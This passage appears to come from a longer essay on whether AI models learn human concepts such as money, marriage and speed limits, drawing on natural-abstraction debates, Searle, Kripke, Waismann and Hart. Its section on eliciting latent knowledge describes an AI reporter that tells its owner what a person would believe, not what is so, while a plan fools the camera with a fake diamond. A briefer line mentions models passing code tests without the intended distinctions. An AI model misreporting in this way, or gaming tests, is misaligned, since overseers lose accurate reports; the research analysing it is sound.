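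Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, reach a similar view from neuroscience. An organism's *Umwelt* is the world as that organism perceives it, which depends on its senses, its body and what matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't see, and they don't see red. The hypothesis is that brains and artificial networks represent things alike to the extent that their senses, goals, resources and data overlap. As evidence, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues note that differences between systems tend to be systematic. People recognise objects mainly by shape, for example, while most conventionally trained image models rely more on texture. If every system were approaching a single best representation, we would expect the remaining differences to look more like random error.

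Bosch and colleagues accept that some concepts may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid object that blocks the way, so a bat and a traffic warden could both recognize a parked car as an obstacle. However, only the warden has any use for the concept of illegal parking.

### What a capable system has to share

Wentworth replied under Harwood's post that only one of the four conditions belongs in his hypothesis, namely that the systems interact with mostly the same environment. Different senses make convergence harder, but a capable enough system can overcome this. Humans can't see radio waves, for example, but the concept became useful to them as their abilities grew. He said that if systems with different goals or constraints failed to converge, that would be just the kind of evidence that would refute him. He did require that the goals reward fairly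 general abilities and that the system have acquired them. Narrower or weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions around them. He can therefore accept that A and B divide the board differently, since flipping squares on a small board doesn't require general intelligence.

In a conversation published in Soto (2024), *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Wentworth gave a reason why general ability would make a system's particular goals matter less to which concepts it learns. In some games, players don't learn what counts as winning until late, and until then it helps to gather resources, information and tools that would be useful for many possible goals. Similarly, a system that has to prepare for goals it doesn't yet know should pick up a wide range of concepts, and learn others quickly when it needs them.

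Soto also asked whether pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale properties of gases. Wentworth said pressure would be useful even to someone who only wanted to predict where one molecule would be later, because the collisions erase any more detailed information.

This answer is less convincing for conventions. A gas has almost nothing else worth tracking, but societies preserve a great deal of information besides their conventions. A landlord can ignore marriage law because bank statements and a reference from the last landlord are better evidence of whether a tenant will pay the rent. The usefulness of a summary therefore depends on the user's goals much more for a society than for a gas. A model trained on text is unusual because it has to predict what landlords, insurers and priests all write, so it needs the distinctions each of them makes, even if it has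 no other use for those distinctions.

People are also part of this model's environment, which affects how Wentworth's remaining condition applies. One reader of Harwood's post pointed out that whether "top half" is natural depends on what you count as the environment. The colours on the board start out random, so nothing about the board favours dividing it into top and bottom or into rim and middle. But if the players count as part of the environment, so do their ways of dividing the board. The reader argued that if A and B play on the same board, A will learn about the rim and the middle in order to predict B.

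But A might not learn B's concept in the form B uses. The players want the same colour on 18 squares and opposite colours on the other 18, which are the 10 rim squares in the top half and the 8 middle squares in the bottom half. A could simply remember these contested squares as the ones that keep changing back. They form an odd shape that doesn't interest B, and A can't tell whether a square is on the rim just from knowing whether it is contested. But A can tell by also using its own division into top and bottom, because a square is on the rim if it is contested and in the top half, or uncontested and in the bottom half. A would then have all the information in B's concept without ever dividing the board as B does.

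The same reader proposed testing naturalness differently, by imagining that cultural evolution ran again. People would probably still have a concept of distance and think that trees are taller than grass, but they would be unlikely to end up with the metre, since other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia. Conventions in Lewis's sense don't reliably pass this test, because he requires each one to have an alternative that would have served. Many of them do pass Wentworth's test, which is whether a concept is useful for prediction in the world as it is. Wentworth's test is more relevant to a system that works among people. The rerun test shows where such a system has to get its information. It could work out the idea of distance from almost any experience of moving around, but it can learn the length of a metre only from people or what they have made.

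### Concepts with a long history

The commenter who doubted that justice could be natural held that a human concept can be recovered as a natural abstraction only if a learner can find it mostly by studying the thing it is a concept of. It seems plausible that a learner could find the concept of a tree this way, but less plausible for justice, which also depends on the accidents that shaped our social instincts.

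A concept can have a long history and still be easy to learn. The reasons a country drives on the left may go back centuries, but the result is a single bit of information, and a learner can get it from traffic without knowing the history. Marriage law is harder to learn because it contains many separate results. Until 1907, for example, English law did not allow a man to marry his dead wife's sister. Nobody could have deduced this rule from the fact that children need years of care, though anyone could look it up. Justice is harder still because people still judge each new case using the instincts its history left behind, and no statute book contains all of those instincts.

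The commenter also pointed out that the best way to compress a file depends on what you want it for if you have to discard some information, but not if the file has to be recoverable exactly. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine variations in colour that human eyes hardly notice, and a format designed for bees might keep different details. If a concept like justice is too complicated for any mind to represent in full, each mind has to simplify it, and minds with different needs may simplify it differently.

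This is a serious difficulty for the claim that any intelligent system would develop the concept of justice by itself. It is less serious for a model trained on billions of pages about what people have found fair and unfair, since those pages record much of what the history produced. The commenter's argument still suggests that the model will need far more of this evidence to learn justice than to learn traffic, and that what it learns may be an approximation.

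### Concepts that depend on the user's own mind

Yudkowsky makes a narrower objection. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took him to reject the natural abstraction hypothesis more or less completely. Wentworth gave this view perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right. But in the comments, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because such concepts are purely for predicting the natural world. He expected less overlap on concepts to do with action, and the least on what he calls *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them.

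Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand", since whether a proof is easy depends on who is reading it. He suggested that an AI might have nothing like effort, and so no concept of easiness. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method they can be solved by, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He allowed that the concept might be general enough for an AI to have something similar. He was more worried about human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), both of which he considers heavily reflective.

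Conventions don't have an obvious place on this scale. Money helps a learner predict what people do, but people also use it to act, and it exists only because of their attitudes. When a commenter on Wentworth's post asked for examples, a reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" (the particle that holds quarks together) and "marriage" as not reflective. Another commenter disagreed about marriage, because people weigh law, religion and tradition differently. Their example was a couple with a divorce and an annulment, and they added that some people would say two men were married while others would call that impossible.

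One way to settle this is to change who applies the concept and keep everything else the same. If a ten-year-old replaces a physicist, different books become easy to understand. But the same couples are still married when a new registrar replaces the old one, and a registrar who denied it would be mistaken. The priest disagrees because he is applying a different public rule, which the registrar could also apply without sharing his faith. Marriage therefore depends on many people's minds but very little on the mind of the person applying the concept, so the original list is roughly right.

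Some other conventions depend more on the people who use them. Contracts often require people to do things within a "reasonable time", and a dinner guest is too late when waiting for him has become annoying. Someone cleaning a kitchen is expected to stop when the remaining dirt isn't worth the trouble. A person can judge this partly by how much trouble it would be for her, but a machine that doesn't get tired can't. It would have to rely on information about how much trouble such work is for people.

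Another participant thought this was always possible, because you can restate any reflective concept as a fact about the person using it. For example, "easy for Ann to understand" describes Ann, whom anyone can study. If we met intelligent aliens, we could in principle learn to predict what they find easy or consider ethical without asking how we would feel in their place.

### Modelling a concept and thinking with it

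Wentworth answered Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. As mentioned earlier, he said that any mind might need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but that an AI would use it very differently than people do. We therefore can't rely on our own experience of such a concept to guess what the AI will do with it. He thought people might still be able to refer to the concept when telling an AI what to do, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it automatically. He also considered the problem less pressing than Yudkowsky did, since he would first want a strong AI's help with science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less.

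His answer separates two ways of having a concept. You can *model* a concept, using it to predict the people who have it, or you can *think with* it, using it to sort things for your own purposes. An anthropologist may be able to tell which foods a community will regard as unclean and still eat them. People usually learn both together. Children learn what counts as stealing while they are learning not to steal, so it is easy to assume that anyone who is good at one is good at the other.

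In the discussion of his post, Wentworth gave an extreme example of an AI that only models. It represents the whole world as quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics. Because its model includes the particles that make up every human, it can predict exactly what people will say about marriage without ever using the concept in its own reasoning. It would take an exam by calculating which marks on the paper would make the examiner award points. Wentworth doesn't expect real AI systems to work like this. The example is meant to show that a system could be very good at dealing with people without using their concepts.

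A more realistic version came from a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but still expects powerful AI to understand humans very well. The commenter argued that human concepts produce some wrong predictions, and that a system would need different concepts to make far fewer. It would understand people by representing the flawed model they use. A historian of medicine understands the four humours in this way. She can explain why a doctor in 1600 bled a patient with a fever, although she would never diagnose anyone that way.

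The comparison works much better for beliefs about nature than for conventions. The historian could predict the doctor's diagnosis perfectly and still know nothing about what was wrong with the patient. But if she can predict perfectly which coins the people of 1600 would accept in payment, and would go on accepting once they had all the facts, she knows what their money was. A better theory of the world could show that there are no humours, but it couldn't show in the same way that a whole country was wrong about what it used as money. For institutional facts, an accurate model of the people is enough to classify things correctly, even for a system that never thinks with the concept itself.

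One participant asked Wentworth whether it matters which of the two a system does if it gives the right answers either way. The participant's example was asking an AI to optimise a company in a way its owners would accept after a lot of deliberation. Wentworth replied that the AI has to interpret the request in its own terms, and its ideas of "the company" and of "accepting" might match the owners' in familiar situations but be very different in others.

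Someone else suggested that the trouble would start when nobody was there to supervise. When a person is present, the AI can predict that person's approval and find out if it is wrong. Otherwise, "would they accept this?" is a question about a hypothetical person, and the AI has to answer it using whatever substitute it developed in training. If its concepts are very unlike ours, that substitute may be a poor one. The participant who had been arguing the other side objected that models are normally trained on records of past events, so a person's presence should make no difference. This is a good reply where people have left plenty of records, as they have about whose kitchen is whose, but it doesn't help with a question people have never had to answer, because there is nothing to check the model against.

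There may also be more than one correct way to describe what people are doing. Another comment in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares humans to a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat's goal as keeping the room at 20 degrees or as keeping only its own sensor at 20 degrees, and nothing about the device determines which is right. The comment suggests that a superintelligent AI would face the same difficulty with us, and that finding "the" human concept would be partly a matter of interpretation. People do give an observer more evidence than a thermostat does, because they explain themselves and correct each other's mistakes. How much this evidence narrows down the possible interpretations differs between money and fairness.

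### Shared human data

Present-day models seem to share many concepts with people and with each other, but optimists and sceptics disagree about why. In 2024 a group at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on the same representation of reality as they get better. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine article, Phillip Isola, the group's senior author, says that language models and image models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". The extent of the convergence is disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models are more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the items overall.

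Critics have a simpler explanation for the similarity between models, which is that they all learn from human beings. People write the text and take the photographs, usually of things other people will want to look at. The cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see. If a language model and an image model have similar concepts of a car, this may be because the people who write about cars and the people who photograph them have the same interests. Adding satellite images and medical scans would make the data more varied, but people designed those instruments too and chose what to record. On this explanation, the similarity is weak evidence about what a system would learn from some other source.

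*Reality and Practice* (2026) offers a related interpretation that draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts the evidence that models converge, but argues that they converge on a system of human use, in which people connect words and images through what they do with them. The categories in this system are useful for compressing information, and the examples within a category resemble each other like members of a family, without necessarily sharing any one feature. The practice also changes over time, so a model learns it as it was when the data were collected.

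The two explanations are much closer for conventions than for electrons. If models' concepts reflect the world, their concept of a wedding reflects what people do at weddings and afterwards. The sceptics' explanation is fairly encouraging about models trained on human data, since that data contains the conventions. But Wentworth's hypothesis, if true, would apply to any capable system that has to deal with people. If shared data are the real cause, the overlap depends on how developers train their models, and it could shrink when they change their methods. They already train models partly by trial and error, for example on programming tasks where the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. A model can pass such tests without making any distinction that the people who wrote them would recognise.

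## The view that a model learns how people judge, not what their rule requires

Defenders of the third view expect a model trained on human text and pictures to learn how people judge, mistakes included, rather than what they are trying to judge. Most of the model's evidence about human categories consists of human judgements, and some of these are mistaken. A historian who has only account books from 1600 is in much the same position. The books record which coins merchants accepted on the day, and some of those coins will have been lead with a thin coat of silver. They don't record which coins people would have gone on accepting if they had known all the facts.

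### The fake tree

The short post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the argument using trees. People have some procedure that turns what they see into a verdict, "tree" or "not a tree". A model that predicts people needs to track this verdict, because it affects what they write, where they look for shade and what they ask a gardener to prune. But a good enough plastic tree gets the same verdict as an oak. To predict someone looking at the plastic tree, the model has to use the procedure that wrongly classifies it as a tree.

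The person is trying to identify real trees, not whatever fools her. She would take back her verdict on the plastic tree if she scratched its trunk, and she might consult a biology textbook on a hard case. One could therefore try to define an actual tree as whatever she would call a tree after all the study she thinks worthwhile. The author sees several problems with this. Her opinions might never settle, they might settle on something wrong, or the study might take longer than she has. Even if the definition works, it is much less useful for predicting what she will do when she walks past the plastic tree this afternoon.

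The model's best guess about the world may include the plastic, while a separate set of more humanlike concepts predicts what people will think. The worry is that neither part has to contain anything that closely matches what people mean by "tree". The author is still somewhat optimistic, largely because some concepts may be useful to almost any learner, so a match might exist. But the author expects a model's concepts to move further from ours as it becomes more capable.

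If they do, careful wording won't help. The post compares the problem to a person in a room with a computer that predicts what a camera will show by simulating molecules. The person understands that you want to know whether there is actually a tree, but he still has to find the tree among the simulated molecules.

One reader thought that feedback in a real environment would solve this, since a model that cuts down trees for someone's approval would have to learn which things she means. The author replied that she can still be fooled, for example if a papier-mâché tree replaces the one the model felled. Another reader suggested that the human procedure, despite its flaws, might be good enough for a system that doesn't pursue any goal very hard. The author found this plausible and said that the argument was about systems far more capable than people.

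### What someone would believe and what is so

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the same gap more precisely. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which looks for training methods that work even in the worst case. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the *predictor*, predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. A second component, the *reporter*, answers the owner's questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using what the predictor has worked out. The owner trains the reporter on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers.

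Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports whether they are in the vault or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. Christiano and his co-authors describe the translator's answer as what a person *should* believe and the simulator's as what a person *would* believe. The two disagree only when a plan is too clever for people to follow, which is also when the owner most needs an honest answer. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture.

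Training on simple scenes doesn't favor the translator over the simulator, and mistakes in the labels favor the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and get 30 wrong, always because a reflection in the glass looks like the diamond. The simulator makes the same 30 mistakes, so it agrees with every label. The translator is right about all 10,000 scenes but is penalized on the 30 that people mislabeled.

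The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to favour the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or change a lot with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can also earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. It guesses a possible world that fits the video and answers as if that world were real, so its answers vary a great deal.

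The post about trees also discusses an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that the truth should be easy to specify. A list of correct answers to questions people can't settle, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics) is true, would distinguish a model's estimate of what is true from its prediction of what people think. The list could be short, since 40 yes-or-no answers pick out one of about a trillion possible combinations. But nobody has the answers, and even a short specification can take an enormous amount of computation to satisfy.

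### When acceptance makes the fact

Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Institutional facts hold only because people accept a rule, so one might expect a prediction of what people believe about them to match the facts.

How people judge and what their rule requires are sometimes the same. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, give the example of a football captain. If the captain is simply whoever everyone regards as captain, a model that predicts that they all regard Priya as captain has the right answer. But suppose the team accepts a rule that the most experienced player is captain. All the players think this is Priya, who has played 61 matches, but an old scorebook shows that Dana has played 64. Dana is then captain under the team's rule, even though nobody believes she is.

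Large communities have to rely mostly on rules, because nobody can form a view about every banknote. Searle observes that a ten-dollar bill that fell from the printing press into a crack in the floor would still be a ten-dollar bill, even if nobody ever saw it. He contrasts this with a cocktail party, which is a cocktail party only if the people there think it is one.

*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* uses the philosopher Brian Epstein's terms to distinguish two parts of Searle's account. A particular bill is money because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issued it, so that fact *grounds* the bill's status as money. The rule that the Bureau must issue a bill for it to be money holds because people collectively accept it, so their acceptance *anchors* the rule. People's attitudes matter only for the anchoring. The grounds are facts about a bill's history, and people can be as wrong about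 those facts as about the age of an oak.

They are less likely to be wrong about the rule. Thomasson (2003) argues in *Realism and Human Kinds* that we have some protection from ignorance and error about our own institutional kinds, because those kinds depend on our beliefs and intentions. People could discover that whales aren't fish, but it is hard to see how they could discover that the Bureau's bills had never been their money. The protection is limited because, as Guala and colleagues point out, people's theories about an institution may differ a good deal from what actually keeps it going. Suppose most people in a country believe that their notes have value because of gold in the central bank, but the bank sold its gold decades ago. The notes are still money, but a model that had learned only the popular explanation would predict that they stopped being money on the day of the sale.

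### A perfect counterfeit

A forger could make a twenty-dollar bill that is indistinguishable by any test from the Bureau's. The bill might circulate for ten years until a bank shreds it with other worn notes. Everyone who handled it would have taken it for money, but under the rule they all accepted, it was not money, because the Bureau didn't issue it. Guala and colleagues remark that someone who makes a dollar bill on their own has made a counterfeit.

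The human simulator classifies this forged bill as money, and the direct translator doesn't. The translator's answer is better, because the people who accepted the bill would agree with it if they saw a film of the forger at work. They would change their judgment of the bill but keep their rule for what counts as money.

Something close to this happened in Portugal in 1925. A London firm printed the Bank of Portugal's 500-escudo notes, and Artur Alves dos Reis used forged papers to persuade it to print a large number for him. These notes lacked only the Bank's authorisation. When the fraud came to light, the Bank withdrew the whole issue and let people exchange their notes. It compensated people for a mistake they could not have avoided, but it didn't conclude that widespread acceptance had made the extra notes genuine.

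Most counterfeits are less convincing than these, which changes what a model needs to learn. Suppose that 100 bills in a million are fakes and cashiers refuse 75 of them. A model that only has to predict what cashiers do does best to copy their checks, because using each bill's true origin would produce 25 wrong predictions. But suppose a bank's counting machine later rejects 24 of the 25 that got through, the police trace some of them, and newspapers report a trial. A bill's origin helps to predict all of these events. Where people have ways of catching their own mistakes, a model that predicts the whole process needs to track the facts as well as people's first judgments.

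The last fake is the perfect one, and no later event reveals it. A model that sees only the bill should call it genuine, because only one of the 999,901 bills that passed both checks is fake. Its mistake comes from an ordinary lack of information, which everyone else shares. The problem that Christiano and colleagues describe arises when the model has the information, perhaps because it has seen the film of the forger, and still answers as a cashier who hasn't seen it would.

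That failure is easier to prevent for money than for trees or diamonds. Statutes, court reports and crime novels all contain the rule about who may issue money, and they describe many people changing their minds about a note when they learn where it came from. Predicting what people would say after further study requires only one more fact, the note's origin, so the study can't go on forever. Central banks also hold confiscated notes that cashiers accepted but laboratories identified as fake. These can serve as training examples where the simulator and the translator give different answers and people know which is right. Burns's argument needed such answers for questions like the Riemann hypothesis, where nobody has them.

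A void marriage can go undetected, like a perfect counterfeit. Suppose a man with a living wife abroad marries again and dies without telling anyone. His second wife, the registrar and the tax office all believe the marriage is valid, but it is void under the law they apply. French law lets a void marriage keep its effects for a spouse who entered it in good faith, but whether she did depends on what she knew on the day, which outsiders can get wrong.

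People's judgements about the rule itself nearly match the facts, because the rule stays in force only while people accept it, and they write a great deal about what they accept. The more the rule depends on things people can't check, the more their judgements about a particular banknote or wedding can differ from the facts. A model that knows the rule perfectly may still need a record, a witness or a laboratory test to apply it.

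### What people call money

In the cases so far, people disagreed only because they lacked facts. Guala and colleagues studied what people call money when they are given the relevant facts. They ran four online studies, with about 200 people in each group.

In the first study, 195 people read about "post-America", where a virus has destroyed the government and the banks. The survivors trade with cigarettes and later switch to shells, or the reverse in another version. Nobody can buy anything with dollar bills. Participants rated the statement "This is money" for each object, from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). The objects in use averaged 4.48 and those out of use 1.62. The old dollar bills averaged 3.75, but participants were sharply divided on them, with 37% totally agreeing that they were money and 28% totally disagreeing.

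Americans might have said this just because they are used to thinking of dollars as money. So the second study, with 206 people, described an invented island where shells replace X-shaped objects called *kayan*, and asked which of them was kayan. The results were much the same. Across the two studies, roughly 40% of people counted only what was now in use, 30% accepted both the current and the defunct currency, and 25% accepted only the objects made for the purpose. More than half still counted the defunct currency. In the fourth study, 195 people repeated a shorter version of the first, and about 61% counted the defunct currency. Education, age, politics and income didn't predict people's answers.

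The participants in the first study knew that the old dollars no longer worked as money in post-America. They also rated the statement "This counts as money in post-America", and the average for those bills was only 1.57. Their other answers therefore don't show that they had the rule wrong. Many seem to use the word "money" for what an object was made to be as well as for the role it has now, as a museum does when it labels a case "Roman money". They were also outsiders to post-America, so their opinions did not help determine what was money there.

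The result complicates the idea that a model learns "how people judge", because people judge differently depending on the question. A model trained on answers to "Is this money?" would predict best by reproducing the split in those answers, so it would learn percentages rather than a verdict. If the same people were instead asked "Does this count as money here?" about the same banknotes, a model trained on their answers would learn something close to a clear rule.

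The third study separated the things that might make an object money. Each of 198 people rated eight objects, covering every combination of three properties: whether people had made the object to be money, whether they traded with it, and whether local norms and the government recognised it. Six of the combinations gave these averages:

| What was true of the object | Average rating, from 1 to 6 |
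|---|---|
| Made to be money only | 3.07 |
| Used in trade only | 3.17 |
| Recognised only | 3.86 |
| Made to be money and used in trade | 4.17 |
| Made to be money and recognised | 5.09 |
| Used in trade and recognised | 5.15 |

Recognition mattered most, and by itself it was enough to bring the average above the midpoint of 3.5. But the participants fell into two groups. About 42% thought that use in trade was enough to make something money, and the other 58% didn't. Philosophers are divided too. Some hold that money is whatever functions as money, and others, like Searle, that it needs a recognised status. One-cent euro coins have that status but rarely function as money, while cigarettes in a prison can be used as money without any such status. Two people can therefore use the same dollar bills all their lives and never find out that they would disagree about whether the cigarettes are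 money. Their shared practice determines which bills they can spend but not what counts as money in general, and a model that learns from the practice inherits this uncertainty.

In the other part of the fourth study, people listed properties of money. They mentioned physical features, such as being green or made of paper, about 38% more often than social ones, such as being a medium of exchange. When a separate group of 195 people chose which properties belonged to money by its nature, 96% chose being a medium of exchange and 66% chose being made of paper. How often people mention a feature is therefore a poor guide to how much they think it matters. A model has to learn which features matter from the way people explain and correct themselves, because word counts would give too much weight to physical features.

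### One word for several regularities

Speed limits give a numerical example of the same problem. Suppose a road's posted limit is 50 km/h, its cameras trigger a fine only at 57 or above, and a typical car does 53 when traffic is light. All three numbers are stable, and each helps predict different things.

| Regularity | Speed | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Posted limit | 50 km/h | Whether an examiner fails a learner driver |
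| Enforced limit | 57 km/h | Who gets a fine in the post |
| Practised speed | 53 km/h | How long a pedestrian has to cross |

A model that predicts examiners, fines and traffic needs all three numbers. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, each could be close to a natural latent over its own set of observations, since any one of several signs, batches of fines or hours of traffic would reveal the relevant number. The average of the three, about 53.3, is neither the posted limit nor the enforced one. So it makes little sense to ask whether the model has learned "the" speed limit without saying which number is meant.

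Charlie Steiner raised this kind of problem in December 2022, when he pointed out that there may be too many natural abstractions. People usually worry that there will be too few, and that a concept like human values won't be one. But people describe each other in many ways, and several of the concepts they use are called "human values". Steiner thought that if any of these is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and that they might even shade into one another without clear gaps. The structure of the world would then provide most, but not almost all, of the information needed to pick out the concept someone means. People would have to choose their examples carefully and be stricter about telling good results from bad ones.

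LessWrong user DragonGod replied that month, in *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, that some abstractions are more natural than others. On this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the more simply it appears in efficient models of the world. We should then expect AI systems to use the most natural version of a concept. For human values, DragonGod guessed that this would be a minimal model of what the different versions have in common, but described the post as unconfident.

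A commenter objected that this seemed to concede Steiner's point, because the concept a system would learn is still not the one people want it to act on. When the commenter asked what the minimal model could be used for, DragonGod said that a powerful system could safely optimise for it. The exchange ended without an argument for that claim.

We can test both positions on the speed limit. DragonGod is right that the three numbers are not equally basic. If the council lowers the posted limit to 30, the cameras' threshold will probably drop to a little above 30, and most drivers will slow down too. The posted limit is more natural in the sense that an efficient model would store it and use it, along with information about cameras and drivers, to work out much of the rest.

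But this doesn't tell the model what someone means. A driving instructor who says "keep to the limit" means 50. A passenger who says "just go at the normal speed" probably means 53, and a friend who says "you won't get done for that" is thinking of 57. Looking for what the three have in common doesn't help either. All three standards allow 45 and rule out 80, but they differ on 54, which is the sort of case someone might need to ask about.

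For conventions, Steiner's argument is stronger than the reply. Institutions routinely produce several regularities under one name, because the people who write a rule, enforce it and live under it have different roles. DragonGod's idea that naturalness comes in degrees helps explain how a model might organise these regularities, but not which of them an instruction refers to.

The difficulty is still smaller for a speed limit than for human values. Choosing among three known options takes fewer than two yes-or-no questions on average, and a single word such as "posted" or "enforced" is enough. People often leave this word out because they expect the listener to know which regularity they mean. A model trained on human writing also has evidence of which one they mean, from the replies people give when someone guesses wrong.

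## What a convention says about new cases and finer distinctions

A driving instructor can make clear with one word which speed limit she means, but that won't settle whether the limit applies to something new on the road. Suppose a firm starts delivering parcels in plastic balls, a metre across, that roll along the high street by themselves. Even a model that had learned every fine, driving test and traffic count in the town's history without error would have to go beyond them to decide whether the limit applies to the balls.

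On one view, what people meant by the rule in the past already determines how to apply it correctly in future, so the model can be wrong about the balls. The philosopher Saul Kripke called this view "classical realism", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. On the opposing view, people's practice doesn't settle every case, and where it doesn't, no answer is right or wrong until somebody decides. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can't show which view is correct, because its guarantee covers only observations whose probabilities both learners already agree on.

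### Plus and quus

Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein contains the best-known attack on classical realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes. Suppose every number you have added was smaller than 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells you the answer should have been 5. She claims that you have always used "plus" to mean *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke admits that her claim is wild, but it fits every sum you had done before.

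If you reply that you were following a general instruction you learned at school, the sceptic can give the words of that instruction a strange reading too. You could also reply that you are disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry gets 28 for 19 + 19, and if her dispositions fixed her meaning, 28 would be correct. You also have no disposition to add numbers so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers.

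Simon Blackburn tried to extend people's dispositions to such numbers. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He suggested that a person may likewise be disposed to give the right sum for numbers she could never take in. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion now. His reply raises a difficulty for anyone who defines the correct use of a concept as whatever people would say after enough study. If the study has to change them that much, it is unclear why their later verdict should determine what they mean now.

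A learner's difficulty is partly that many rules can fit the same cases. Suppose the things on a road differ in only three ways: whether they have an engine, whether they have wheels and whether they carry a person. That makes 8 types of thing, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which types the speed limit covers. If the police have dealt with five of the types, eight rules still fit everything they have done. With more features, the number of possible rules quickly becomes enormous, as Yudkowsky points out in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. Like Wentworth's baby learning "apple", any learner has to favour some rules before it sees any cases, and most learners favour simple ones.

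This explains why a model would probably answer 125, but it doesn't answer the sceptic. She lets you consult every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and argues that none of them makes it true that you meant plus.

Kripke thought it "insane and intolerable" to conclude that nobody means anything. His solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, relies on other people. We say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes aren't bizarre. Such judgments are useful, for instance when we choose a grocer to buy five apples from. Critics object that this solution assumes people can comply with a norm, which the sceptic denied.

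The proposal suits conventions, whatever its merits for arithmetic, since conventions exist only because people go on in the same way as each other. A model that answers 5 is wrong by this standard. But if people have no shared inclination about the rolling balls, the standard doesn't determine a right answer for that case. George Wilson reads Kripke's argument as showing that what we mean by a word is settled only over time, so there would be no right answer yet for the model to give.

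### The cat next door

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher who had worked with Wittgenstein, made a milder claim in 1945, that most of our words for things in the world have *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which past usage and all the other facts don't settle whether the word applies. In Waismann's example, you see a cat in the next room, and it purrs when you stroke it. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Nothing anyone has said about cats decides between the two, because everyone assumed that cats don't do such things.

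Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. We can't close the gaps in the definition of "cat" this way because we don't know where they are.

People's hesitation about vague words also shows up in data. The psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people the same questions two weeks apart, according to a passage quoted in *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*. People changed their answers 22% of the time on borderline questions, such as whether an olive is a fruit, and under 3% of the time on clear ones. A model trained on such answers would learn that people are unsure about olives. The answers would not prepare it for the cat, since people who have only met ordinary cats answer without hesitation.

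Waismann also applied his idea to gold, imagining a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would now reply that gold is the element with atomic number 79, so scientists could find out whether the new substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this but note that people classify things for many purposes besides science. Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, even though biologists group them with oranges.

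Whoever is right about gold, conventions are more likely to leave cases undecided, because no laboratory test could show whether a rolling plastic ball is a vehicle. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. A learner needs this distinction because further tests may tell us what the animal next door is if we just don't know, but if the meaning of "cat" has a gap there, even perfect information about the animal won't settle whether it is a cat.

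### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that every general word must have a *core* of standard cases for people to communicate, and that around this core is a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which new inventions keep adding to. Judges have to decide these debatable cases, whereas philosophers can leave them open.

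In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the rule, so in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Some decisions are still better than others, judged by some idea of what the law ought to be. Even if a model correctly predicts that the judge will ban roller skates, they aren't banned until the judge decides.

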